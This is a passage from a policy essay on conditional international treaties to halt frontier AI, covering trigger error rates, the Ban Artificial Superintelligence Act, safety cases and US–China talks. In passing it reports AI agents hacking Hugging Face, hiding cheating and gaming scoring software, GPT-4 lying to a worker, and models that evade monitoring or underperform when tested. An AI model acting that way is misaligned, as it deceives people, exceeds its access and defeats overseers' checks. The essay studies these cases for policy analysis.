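Opponents of regulation take the opposite position for several reasons. Some think even a dangerous model would do limited harm, or that a halt would delay important cures. Others object to the regulator itself. Reece (2026) quotes the technology newsletter Stratechery, whose author would rather "roll the dice" than accept global regulation of intelligence, because "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." For someone with this view, every halt restricts freedom, however accurate the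 tests that trigger it.

The groups also disagree about how many models are dangerous, which matters as much as the ratio. If only one model in 500 is dangerous, the same test gives an average of 0.9 true alarms and about 50 false ones for every 500 models. Halting flagged models is then worthwhile only if a missed danger does more than about 55 times as much harm as a needless halt.

### Remedies and the errors they add

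The most obvious remedy for a biased or careless institute is to have several. In the same example, suppose each institute runs its own test, the tests are equally good, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who must raise the alarm | Dangerous models missed | Needless halts |
|---|---|---|
| One institute | 1.0 | 49 |
| Either of two | 0.1 | 93 |
| Both of two | 1.9 | 5 |
| At least two of three | 0.3 | 14 |
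| All three | 2.7 | 0.5 |

With two institutes, the parties have to choose which error to increase. Needless halts are almost twice as common as with a single institute if either the American or the Chinese institute can halt a model alone, and missed dangers are almost twice as common if both must agree to halt it. A majority of three reduces both errors compared with a single institute and limits the damage from capture. If one of the three always cleared its own country's models, the other two would have to agree to halt them, as in the third row. The treaty would then miss more dangers but would still work.

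The weak point is the assumption that the institutes' mistakes are independent. Institutes that copy each other's tests or rely on the same information from developers will tend to make the same mistakes, and a model that hides its abilities could fool all of them. The parties would have to pay for different testing methods as well as separate institutes. They would also have to find a third institute that both Washington and Beijing trust.

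Requiring a supermajority to start a halt has the same effect as the last row of the table, protecting developers from a hasty decision but causing the body to miss dangerous models more often. Requiring a supermajority to end a halt has the opposite effect, and a small group of overcautious members could keep a harmless model out of use for years. Opponents of regulation would presumably want the first rule and pause advocates the second. A treaty with both would tend to preserve the status quo, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with old and new reactors.

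Published criteria would have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic could not easily dispute a concern that nobody had explained to it. They also make it harder for officials to favor one company. But developers can train their models to stay just short of a published limit, which leads to more missed alarms. The parties could reduce this by publishing the standard and the reasons for each decision while keeping the test questions secret.

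Appeals correct some false alarms, but only developers have a strong reason to bring them. Nobody loses money when the trigger body wrongly clears a model, so over time appeals would make the body more lenient. Allowing the dissenting institute or the evaluators to appeal against a clearance would partly offset this. The treaty would also have to specify whether training continues during an appeal. Letting it continue would give a dangerous model extra months to improve, but pausing it would prolong a false alarm.

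Time-limited halts are probably the best answer to excess caution. Under an open-ended halt, the safest choice for an official's career is to do nothing, but if the halt lapses after a month, somebody has to give reasons for extending it. A short halt also does much less harm if it turns out to be needless. If that harm grows in proportion to the halt's length, a person who thinks a missed danger is only twice as bad as a needless ten-year halt should think it 240 times as bad as a needless one-month halt, and should then want the trigger body to act on the alarms in the example. The drawback is that more dangers would be missed, since a halt could lapse while the institutes were still arguing.

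The parties could combine these rules by letting any one of three institutes start a one-month halt and requiring two to extend it. In the example, the first step would stop nearly all dangerous models and about 133 harmless ones, and the second would leave about 14 harmless models under a longer halt. Pause advocates would object that the halt would end after a month for 0.3 dangerous models, and opponents of regulation would object that inspectors would interrupt more than a quarter of all frontier training runs.

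## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the charge of a ban in waiting

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Critics object that it would outlaw AI that people already use. The bill is a national ban rather than a conditional treaty, but a treaty's trigger would have to define many of the same things, so the trigger body could also end up applying a definition of danger that covers too much.

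### What the Act would prohibit

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the Act would permanently ban superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Three weeks before the bill appeared, its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, published a wider definition in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill's wording is better, since current models already match people at a broad range of tasks. But what it covers still depends heavily on whose performance counts, because a model can outperform the average adult at most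 written tasks and still do worse than specialists.

The Act would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

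The Act also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such traits, and a system with any one of them is banned. This rule has drawn the sharpest criticism.

Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Forkast called it more of a legislative marker than a near-term threat to the companies. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" targeting only recursive self-improvement. He thought this narrower bill might attract some Republicans.

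### Whether the traits describe existing AI

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes the libertarian case against the Act. It points out that the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any trait on the bill's list, even inside a company, and that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The sponsors said when they introduced the bill that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list, so by the sponsors' own account the Act would ban existing models.

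Reason and Roll Call between them name five of the six traits.

| Trait | Evidence from existing models | Do they have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Anthropic has met its own threshold for this, and METR found that its models were improving about twice as fast as before | Very probably |
| Hacking into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
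| Deceiving humans | GPT-4 lied to a worker during a test in 2023 | Yes |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Models pass written tests, but a laboratory trial gave ambiguous results | Unclear |
| Modifying its own functions | Agents can edit the software that runs them, but do not normally retrain themselves | Depends on what "functions" means |

The research trait covers a system that can "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Reason concedes that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly", but argues that "automate" needs no such judgment. Its argument about "automate" is the weaker one, because automating the process most naturally means doing all or nearly all of it, and people still do part of the work. Barrett (2026), in *AI is now building its own successor*, reported on disclosures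 by two leading companies that AI is increasingly building its next version, which is a matter of degree. But "greatly accelerate" very probably applies already, since it would be odd for a company whose own safety policy calls a doubling dramatic to deny in court that it was great.

The deception trait is the broadest. Before GPT-4's release, testers from the organization now called METR had it ask a human worker to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. A ban on systems that can deceive people would therefore cover GPT-4, which even PauseAI would allow. More recent evidence of AI deceiving people is less clear than it looks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the Hugging Face agents tried to hide their cheating and admitted to one another that they were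 breaking their supervisors' rules, but the investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to fool scoring software.

Reason is therefore right about the main point, since at least two of the traits, and probably three, describe models already in use. The sponsors do want to stop frontier development for a while, so they intend the bill to affect frontier companies. But a ban on possession, unlike a pause on new training, would also cover existing models. Such a ban is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems, or with a charter system that assumes some advanced AI will be legal.

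Some people who want strict regulation also object to the Act. Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that America needed an AI agency and still thinks so, considers this bill excessive. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### What a narrower trigger would cost

People who call a conditional treaty a ban in waiting can mean that today's models already meet its trigger for a halt, that no developer could ever meet the standard for resuming, or that governments would keep expanding their power to halt development. Reason's article supports the claim about the trigger. Its complaint about definitions applies to an agreement between states, though its complaint about prison sentences does not. A treaty that required a halt once a model could greatly accelerate AI research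 would probably require one on the day it took effect.

Proponents can answer that they would write a narrower trigger. It could require several traits together, such as hacking ability and repeated attempts to avoid shutdown. It could also depend on what a model does under fixed test conditions instead of what it "could lead to". Negotiators could test the trigger on the best existing models before anyone signed. If any of them met it, negotiators would have to rewrite the trigger or admit that they were agreeing to an immediate pause.

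This would prevent an accidental ban, but it may leave too little time to carry out a halt. In the earlier illustration, doubling the pace of research cut a 12-month margin to six months, exactly the time a halt requires. If negotiators noticed that current models already met a trigger set at a doubling and raised it to a fivefold speedup, the margin would be only 2.4 months when the trigger was met, and the halt would come more than three months too late.

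A research trigger that covers today's models may therefore mean that the treaty is late rather than badly drafted. Opponents of regulation will not accept this, since they doubt that faster research leads to loss of control. But proponents who promise both a trigger well above current AI and plenty of time to stop are probably promising too much. The problem is smaller for abilities such as weapons design, where a higher trigger does not speed up the danger.

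### Whether anyone could prove that it is safe to resume

The Observatory's essay suggested a limit of 0.002% a year on the risk of loss of control. The simplest evidence for such a low risk would be a long record without an accident. If a system has run for n years without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its yearly failure rate is below about 3/n. (The 3 is used because, when three failures are expected, the chance of seeing none is about 5%.) Showing that the risk is below 0.002% would therefore require about 3 ÷ 0.00002 = 150,000 system-years without an accident, where one system-year is one model in operation for a year.

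| Highest acceptable risk per year | Trouble-free system-years needed | Time needed with 50 models in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 6 years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 60 years |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 600 years |
| 0.002% | 150,000 | 3,000 years |

Running many copies of each model would not help much. Copies share the same flaws and can act together, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, so a company that ran 150,000 copies for a year would have something closer to one system than to 150,000 separate ones. Developers also replace models every few months, and a good record for an old model is weak evidence about a more capable one.

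The nuclear industry could not pass this test either. By 2011 all the world's reactors together had run for only about 14,000 reactor-years, and there had been accidents. Engineers get much lower figures for individual reactors by estimating how often each pump, valve and backup fails, and how often they would all fail together.

A safety case for AI could work similarly. A developer might argue that loss of control requires a model to attempt it, get past the monitoring and then break out of its containment. The limit would hold if the chance of an attempt was below 10% a year, the monitoring missed fewer than one attempt in 500, and the containment failed in fewer than one case in ten, because 0.1 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.00002. By the same rule of thumb, supporting these figures would take 30 system-years without an attempt (about seven months with 50 models in use), 1,500 trials of the monitoring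 and 30 of the containment, all without a failure. Together, the three results would give at least 85% confidence, and a few more trials could raise this to 95%.

The weak point is the multiplication, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If any model that can fool the monitoring can also break the containment, the third safeguard adds nothing and the risk is 0.02%, ten times the limit. The trials also mean little if the model recognizes them and holds back. A developer would need evidence that does not depend on the model's cooperation, such as tests showing that it lacks a necessary ability even after training meant to bring that ability out, or a reliable way to read its intentions from its inner workings. Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who set out the main types of safety case in 2024, put inability first because it is the easiest to argue. But that argument stops working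 as models improve, and it presumably no longer applies to a model that has triggered a halt.

No developer could make the full argument today. OpenAI's agents attempted an attack, nobody acted on the early signs, and the automatic shutdown failed in September. But a developer might be able to make the argument in the future. Opponents are right that a treaty that demanded proof from experience alone would be a permanent ban. A treaty that accepts a structured argument would be a long halt at present, and its length would depend on progress in monitoring and interpretability, the study of models' inner workings.

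### Whether governments would widen the power to halt

The remaining version of the charge applies even when the wording is sound, because a government that has built an agency, a register of chips and a legal power to stop training may find other uses for them. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models before release. Reason (2025) found it ominous that the testing program would also have to recommend responses to superintelligence, including potential nationalization. This criticism of a domestic program applies at least as well to a treaty whose inspectors would hold information about every large developer.

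Compute thresholds give some idea of how far such a power could spread.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest proposal for an international agreement | 10²¹ | Varies with the proposal |
| Loosest proposal for an international agreement | 10²⁵ | Varies with the proposal |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Extra duties to assess and reduce risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | 10²⁵ | Development pauses |
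| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Testing before release |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Duty to publish a safety framework, for large companies |

The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collected set compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. A cluster of 16 H100 chips would need less than a day to reach the lowest threshold and some 20 years to reach the highest. The highest would apply to a few dozen companies at most, while the lowest would include many universities and start-ups.

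A treaty's threshold could fall from 10²⁵ to 10²¹ without anyone abusing the treaty. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, the threshold would have to fall that far in a little over eight years to keep covering the same capability. Officials who lowered it for that reason would look like officials who were extending their authority. A treaty could distinguish these cases by naming a reference model and allowing the institutes to lower the threshold only if they showed that the smaller amount of computation now produced an equally capable model.

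The table also suggests that a treaty's restrictions could widen without any change to its compute threshold. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP has extra duties in Europe but would have to stop work under the American bill. Governments that had agreed to inspect every model above that threshold could later turn it into a limit.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on AI. It restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022 and a year later extended the rules to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just outside them, but President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow sales of one of the banned chips to China. He had already revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies can also dismantle their own safeguards. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cites a Financial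 Times report that OpenAI, shortly after warning about Astra's hacking abilities, broke up the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous.

California had the best-known fight of this kind. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan and the ability to shut a model down. Opponents worried that a state agency could change the computation figure from 2027, although the $100 million minimum would still have protected small developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly on the grounds that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. That is an argument for a wider law, but the law that followed, SB 53, was narrower and relies mainly on disclosure. The state senate had passed it 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy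 and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025).

So the power to regulate AI has shrunk about as often as it has grown, at least in the United States. This is moderately good evidence that such power doesn't inevitably widen, but weaker evidence about a treaty, because none of these rules involved inspectors in two countries or applied to an industry that had already stopped.

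### The case against precautionary limits

Some opponents reject the idea of preparing a halt at all, so better drafting would not satisfy them. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades because hospitals, companies and governments adopt new methods slowly. They think ordinary safeguards such as audits, monitoring and limits on a system's permissions can keep people in control, and they consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of AI's risks. They also think policies to stop the technology from spreading would concentrate it in a few hands and make society more fragile. They prefer resilience, meaning better defenses and the ability to recover from harm.

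Their argument was about drastic measures in general, so it applies to a conditional treaty's halt but much less to its inspections, because they also want governments to collect better evidence about AI's risks. The events of 2026 have weakened one of their premises. AI companies adopt their own products immediately, so slow adoption elsewhere did not prevent AI from speeding up AI research. The Hugging Face incident can support either side, because ordinary monitoring would have caught the agents earlier, but OpenAI had not turned it on.

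Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes global controls more directly. In a 2023 paper on existential risk and global governance, he argued that governments could not enforce worldwide bans on AI without dangerous surveillance and coercion, and that some states would ignore the bans anyway. Thierer, who has long argued that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes, prefers continuous cooperation between governments, companies and professional bodies, with flexible standards instead of binding limits.

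This is a serious objection to any treaty that tries to control small developers. It is weaker against one that monitors a few hundred large data centers, which would need less surveillance than banks or chemical plants already undergo. The claim about the worst case also depends on whether people can recover from it. People usually learn from a bad product or a crashed aircraft, so it makes sense to let companies experiment and correct mistakes later. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the same is true of AI. It is not true if loss of control is possible and permanent, and proponents need only think such a loss reasonably likely to want a halt prepared.

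### What ends the restriction if nobody acts

Much of the disagreement over a ban in waiting is about what happens when officials are slow, divided or absent. American bills have handled this in very different ways.

| Restriction | What ends it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's pause | A fully staffed department with clear rules | It continues |
| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | A new law | It continues |
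| Sanders's moratorium on data centers | A law that protects the public from AI | It continues |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program | Seven years without renewal | It ends |
| The Observatory's treaty | Not stated | Not stated |

The pause's exit condition is easy to check but has little to do with danger. Congress could keep the pause in force for years by refusing to fund the department, even if every expert thought AI was safe, and the department could end it while AI was still dangerous by hiring quickly and writing poor rules. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would impose a moratorium until Congress passed legislation to safeguard the public, so any group able to block that legislation could prolong it.

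The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is a better model for a treaty in two respects. Its program expires after seven years unless renewed, according to the bill tracker LegisTrack. The energy secretary could replace the definition of an advanced system only with Congress's approval, according to another tracker, CongressDocket. A treaty could likewise require governments, not only their institutes, to approve any widening of what it covers.

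An expiry date does not guarantee that a ban will end. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. If the ban did end on schedule, a developer or a government could stockpile chips beforehand and train a much larger model the day after. Exemptions for medical or scientific AI would reduce the benefits lost during a halt, but inspectors would have to check that a model labelled "medical" was not a general one.

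Lifting the halt in stages would deal with several of these problems. The treaty could let developers use three times as much computation once the institutes had accepted a safety case, then make them wait six months before the next increase. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, they would pass 10²⁷ at the fifth step, two years after the first if every safety case succeeded. Each step would need evidence about a model only slightly larger than one people had already studied, and a failed step would stop the next increase without another full halt. The treaty would also need a deadline for the institutes' answer and a rule for missed deadlines. Opponents of regulation would still have reason to call the treaty a ban if a missed deadline counted as a refusal, but counting it as approval would mean an institute could let a dangerous model through by doing nothing.

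## The United States, China and the objection that a halt loses the race

Even a well-drafted treaty can fail if only one party obeys it. Opponents of regulation object that a halt would stop American companies while Chinese developers carried on in secret, and Beijing has reason to fear the reverse. The White House reached separate AI agreements with China and with American companies within a week in September 2026. The two texts are a good indication of how much restraint each government would accept at the time.

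### What the companies promised Trump

On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's new name for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls:

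1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

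Under the Accord, no capability or audit result obliges a company to stop training. The closest requirement is to fix problems promptly, which leaves open whether training can continue in the meantime. A worrying audit would go to the company's directors, who could keep it from the government.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

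Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start", Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks seems to welcome precautions that companies choose but to object once an agency can refuse them permission, which is consistent with his complaint that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI". He was talking about American rules, but he would presumably like a treaty's trigger body even less, because it would have the same power and would answer partly to Beijing. The vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

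### What the hotline commits the governments to

Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

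The American version appeared in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), it is almost identical, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI".

| | White House Accord | US–China dialogue and channel | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Six American companies | Two governments | At least the same two governments |
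| Trigger | None | None, and no definition of an incident | A defined sign of danger |
| Duty to report | To the company's board | None stated | To the trigger body |
| Duty to halt | None | None | Yes, once the trigger is met |

Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reported that economic officials meeting in New York before the summit discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". The published outcome mentions incidents but not early warnings. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

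A hotline can lead to firmer commitments, but that may take years. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident or unauthorized act that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A hotline also depends on both sides answering. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined the Pentagon's call.

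The hotline would have been little use during the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible and the US government would have had nothing to report.

### What each government says it wants

Trump holds that the United States is ahead and should stay ahead. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and reports his view that a slowdown would let China catch up quickly. A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down such cooperation, although his government had just agreed to the dialogue.

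Trump objected in September to a slowdown proposed by American executives. His objection is fair against the early steps of Amodei's plan, which would begin with American companies and reach China only in its last step. It is weaker against a conditional treaty, which would require China to stop too. Against such a treaty, the objection depends on whether China could cheat.

China objected to the same plan for the opposite reason. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. TechRadar reports that Beijing called the appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Beijing was objecting to a plan to keep China behind, so a treaty that treated both countries equally would avoid much of the complaint,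 though China could still object if the treaty froze an American lead.

Chinese officials have sounded more willing to talk than Trump has. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports a spokesperson's offer to continue the AI talks. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Xi's statement that AI must develop under human control with Trump's repeated dismissals of fears that it could threaten humanity. But this is weak evidence that China would accept inspectors, because a country gives up little by talking, and one that is behind gains from anything that slows the leader.

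Other governments have accepted that the danger is shared. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in November, describes the risks of frontier models as inherently global and beyond the power of any one state, company or international organization to manage. The United States and China could agree with that description without giving anything up.

### Which country would have to stop first

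The conditional treaty proposed in the TIME essay would halt all potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to loss of control. If the United States and China stopped on the same day, the United States would keep its lead, at least for as long as the halt held.

The provisions that Scholefield and colleagues published later would pause development of an individual model when institutes found it too risky. If American models are the most capable, they would probably be paused first. Chinese developers could then keep training until their own models reached the same level, which would end the American lead without anyone violating the treaty. Trump's worry that China would catch up is therefore reasonable under these provisions.

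If everyone has to stop at once, an American company that goes too far could force a Chinese company to halt a model well below the danger level. China would then want a say in how quickly American companies approached the trigger, which is close to asking for a speed limit.

### Why cheating may be most tempting at the trigger

An immediate pause would stop both countries while AI is less capable, when a few months of secret training might gain little. A conditional treaty would require them to stop when their best systems are closest to the dangerous capability. That capability may also be the one that wins the race, so even a short period of cheating could be decisive by then.

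Proponents can answer that the fear of losing control should also be greatest at that point. If either government wins the race with a system it cannot control, both lose.

An example with invented numbers shows when this answer works. Suppose a country gains 1 unit by winning the race while the danger is far away and 10 units by winning at the trigger, and loses the same amount by falling behind. If either country loses control, both lose 100 units. If the rival is already cheating, cheating too adds no further risk and cancels the rival's advantage.

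| Situation | Value of cheating if the rival obeys | The country obeys if the chance that its rival is cheating is |
|---|---|---|
| Far from danger, perceived risk 2% | −1.0 | Below 51% |
| At the trigger, perceived risk still 2% | +7.8 | It does not obey |
| At the trigger, perceived risk 10% | −1.0 | Below 10% |
| At the trigger, perceived risk 20% | −12.0 | Below 60% |

In the second row, for instance, a country that cheats has a 98% chance of gaining 10 units and a 2% chance of losing 100, so its expected gain is 9.8 − 2 = 7.8 units. The same country would have obeyed earlier, when the prize was smaller. It would keep obeying at the trigger only if its estimate of the risk rose from 2% to more than about 9%.

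So the counterargument holds only if both governments' fear rises along with the prize. If Beijing puts the risk at 20% and Washington puts it at 2%, Washington will want to cheat. Beijing may then decide to race too, because it would face the danger anyway. A US president who thinks the fears are exaggerated is therefore a serious problem for the treaty, even if Xi means what he says about human control.

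John Strand, a security company owner whom TechRadar interviewed, compared the AI race to the nuclear arms race, in which rivals began to discuss limits once the possible consequences became serious enough. But the United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons after both had built large arsenals, whereas a treaty against loss of control has to work before either side builds the AI it forbids.

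The Soviet record on biological weapons is more discouraging. The Soviet Union joined the convention banning them, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. The United States had already ended its own. Opponents fear almost exactly this, a treaty that restrains only the country that obeys it. But the program gained the Soviet Union little, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat until 1992. Shared danger did not keep the Soviet Union from cheating or make it honest about the accident.

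### Wagman's pact between rivals

Wagman assumes that the United States and China will not trust each other. They are also unlikely to agree soon about surveillance, censorship or the military use of AI. She thinks they need to agree only on what would be a catastrophe for both, such as AI that copies itself autonomously, evades oversight or enables severe biological or cyber harm.

They would then negotiate when to slow development instead of how fast it should go. Her proposed signs cover research, test manipulation and computing power. They also include sharp advances towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and development practices that make it harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing. If the signs show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, specified development steps would slow or pause before anyone reaches it.

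Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that obeying becomes the rational choice. In the example, the country that saw a 2% risk expected to gain 7.8 units by cheating. A 40% chance of being caught and losing 20 units would deter it, provided it expected its rival to obey. Early brakes also help, because they apply while the prize is still fairly small.

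She argues from her own experience of fighting money laundering. She led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards in this field. The United States and China are both members. The system works in four steps:

1. Governments agree on common standards.
2. Banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions to a national authority, which can share the information abroad.
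3. Assessors from other countries examine whether each government applies the standards.
4. The FATF publicly lists countries with serious failings, and banks elsewhere become reluctant to deal with them.

An AI version of anti-money-laundering rules could treat chipmakers and cloud providers somewhat like banks. An unexplained jump in computing power would count as a suspicious transaction, and chip monitoring would provide part of the evidence. A country that hid a training run could lose access to chips, cloud services or foreign customers.

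Listing can work quickly. The FATF put Israel on its first blacklist in June 2000. Israel passed a law against money laundering that August and came off the list two years later. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being placed on the milder "grey list" reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average.

But the FATF has never listed the United States or China. Its assessors found in 2016 that American rules on identifying the real owners of companies did not meet its standard, yet the United States faced no comparable penalty. This kind of pressure works on countries that depend on the financial system more than it depends on them. The United States and China would be the most important parties to an AI pact and also the hardest to punish.

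Financial monitoring can also work despite many failures. The United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money. Large training runs should be much easier to find than bank transfers, because they are few and need a lot of chips and electricity, but a pact could fail completely if it missed even one.

### Where both groups would still object

Pause advocates should like that the pact acts on early warning signs, since their main complaint about triggers is having to wait for proof of a catastrophic ability. But they could object that several of the signs have already appeared, including faster AI research at Anthropic and attempts by OpenAI's agents to manipulate a test. If these count, the pact should require a slowdown or pause on the day it takes effect. If they do not, the negotiators have probably set the trigger too late. The wording "slow or pause"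 also means that two countries that would both rather continue could agree on a token slowdown.

For opponents of regulation, Wagman's pact has the advantage of binding China without permanently limiting the pace of AI development. Her list of catastrophes also leaves out disputes about bias or jobs, which should make it harder to turn the trigger body into a general AI regulator. Opponents could still object that companies increase their computing power for ordinary commercial reasons, so an alarm based on it would often be false. Someone also has to judge whether safeguards are keeping up, and a Chinese official might judge this differently when the model is American.

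Their more difficult objection is that inspections could enable spying. To measure how much AI research is automated, inspectors would need to see how a company's best systems work, and much of what they saw would be useful to a rival or an army. The United States would have to let information about its lead reach China to prove that it was not extending that lead. The parties could limit inspectors to chip counts and energy use, which reveal less, but these measures would miss some of the signs on Wagman's list, such as attempts to manipulate tests.
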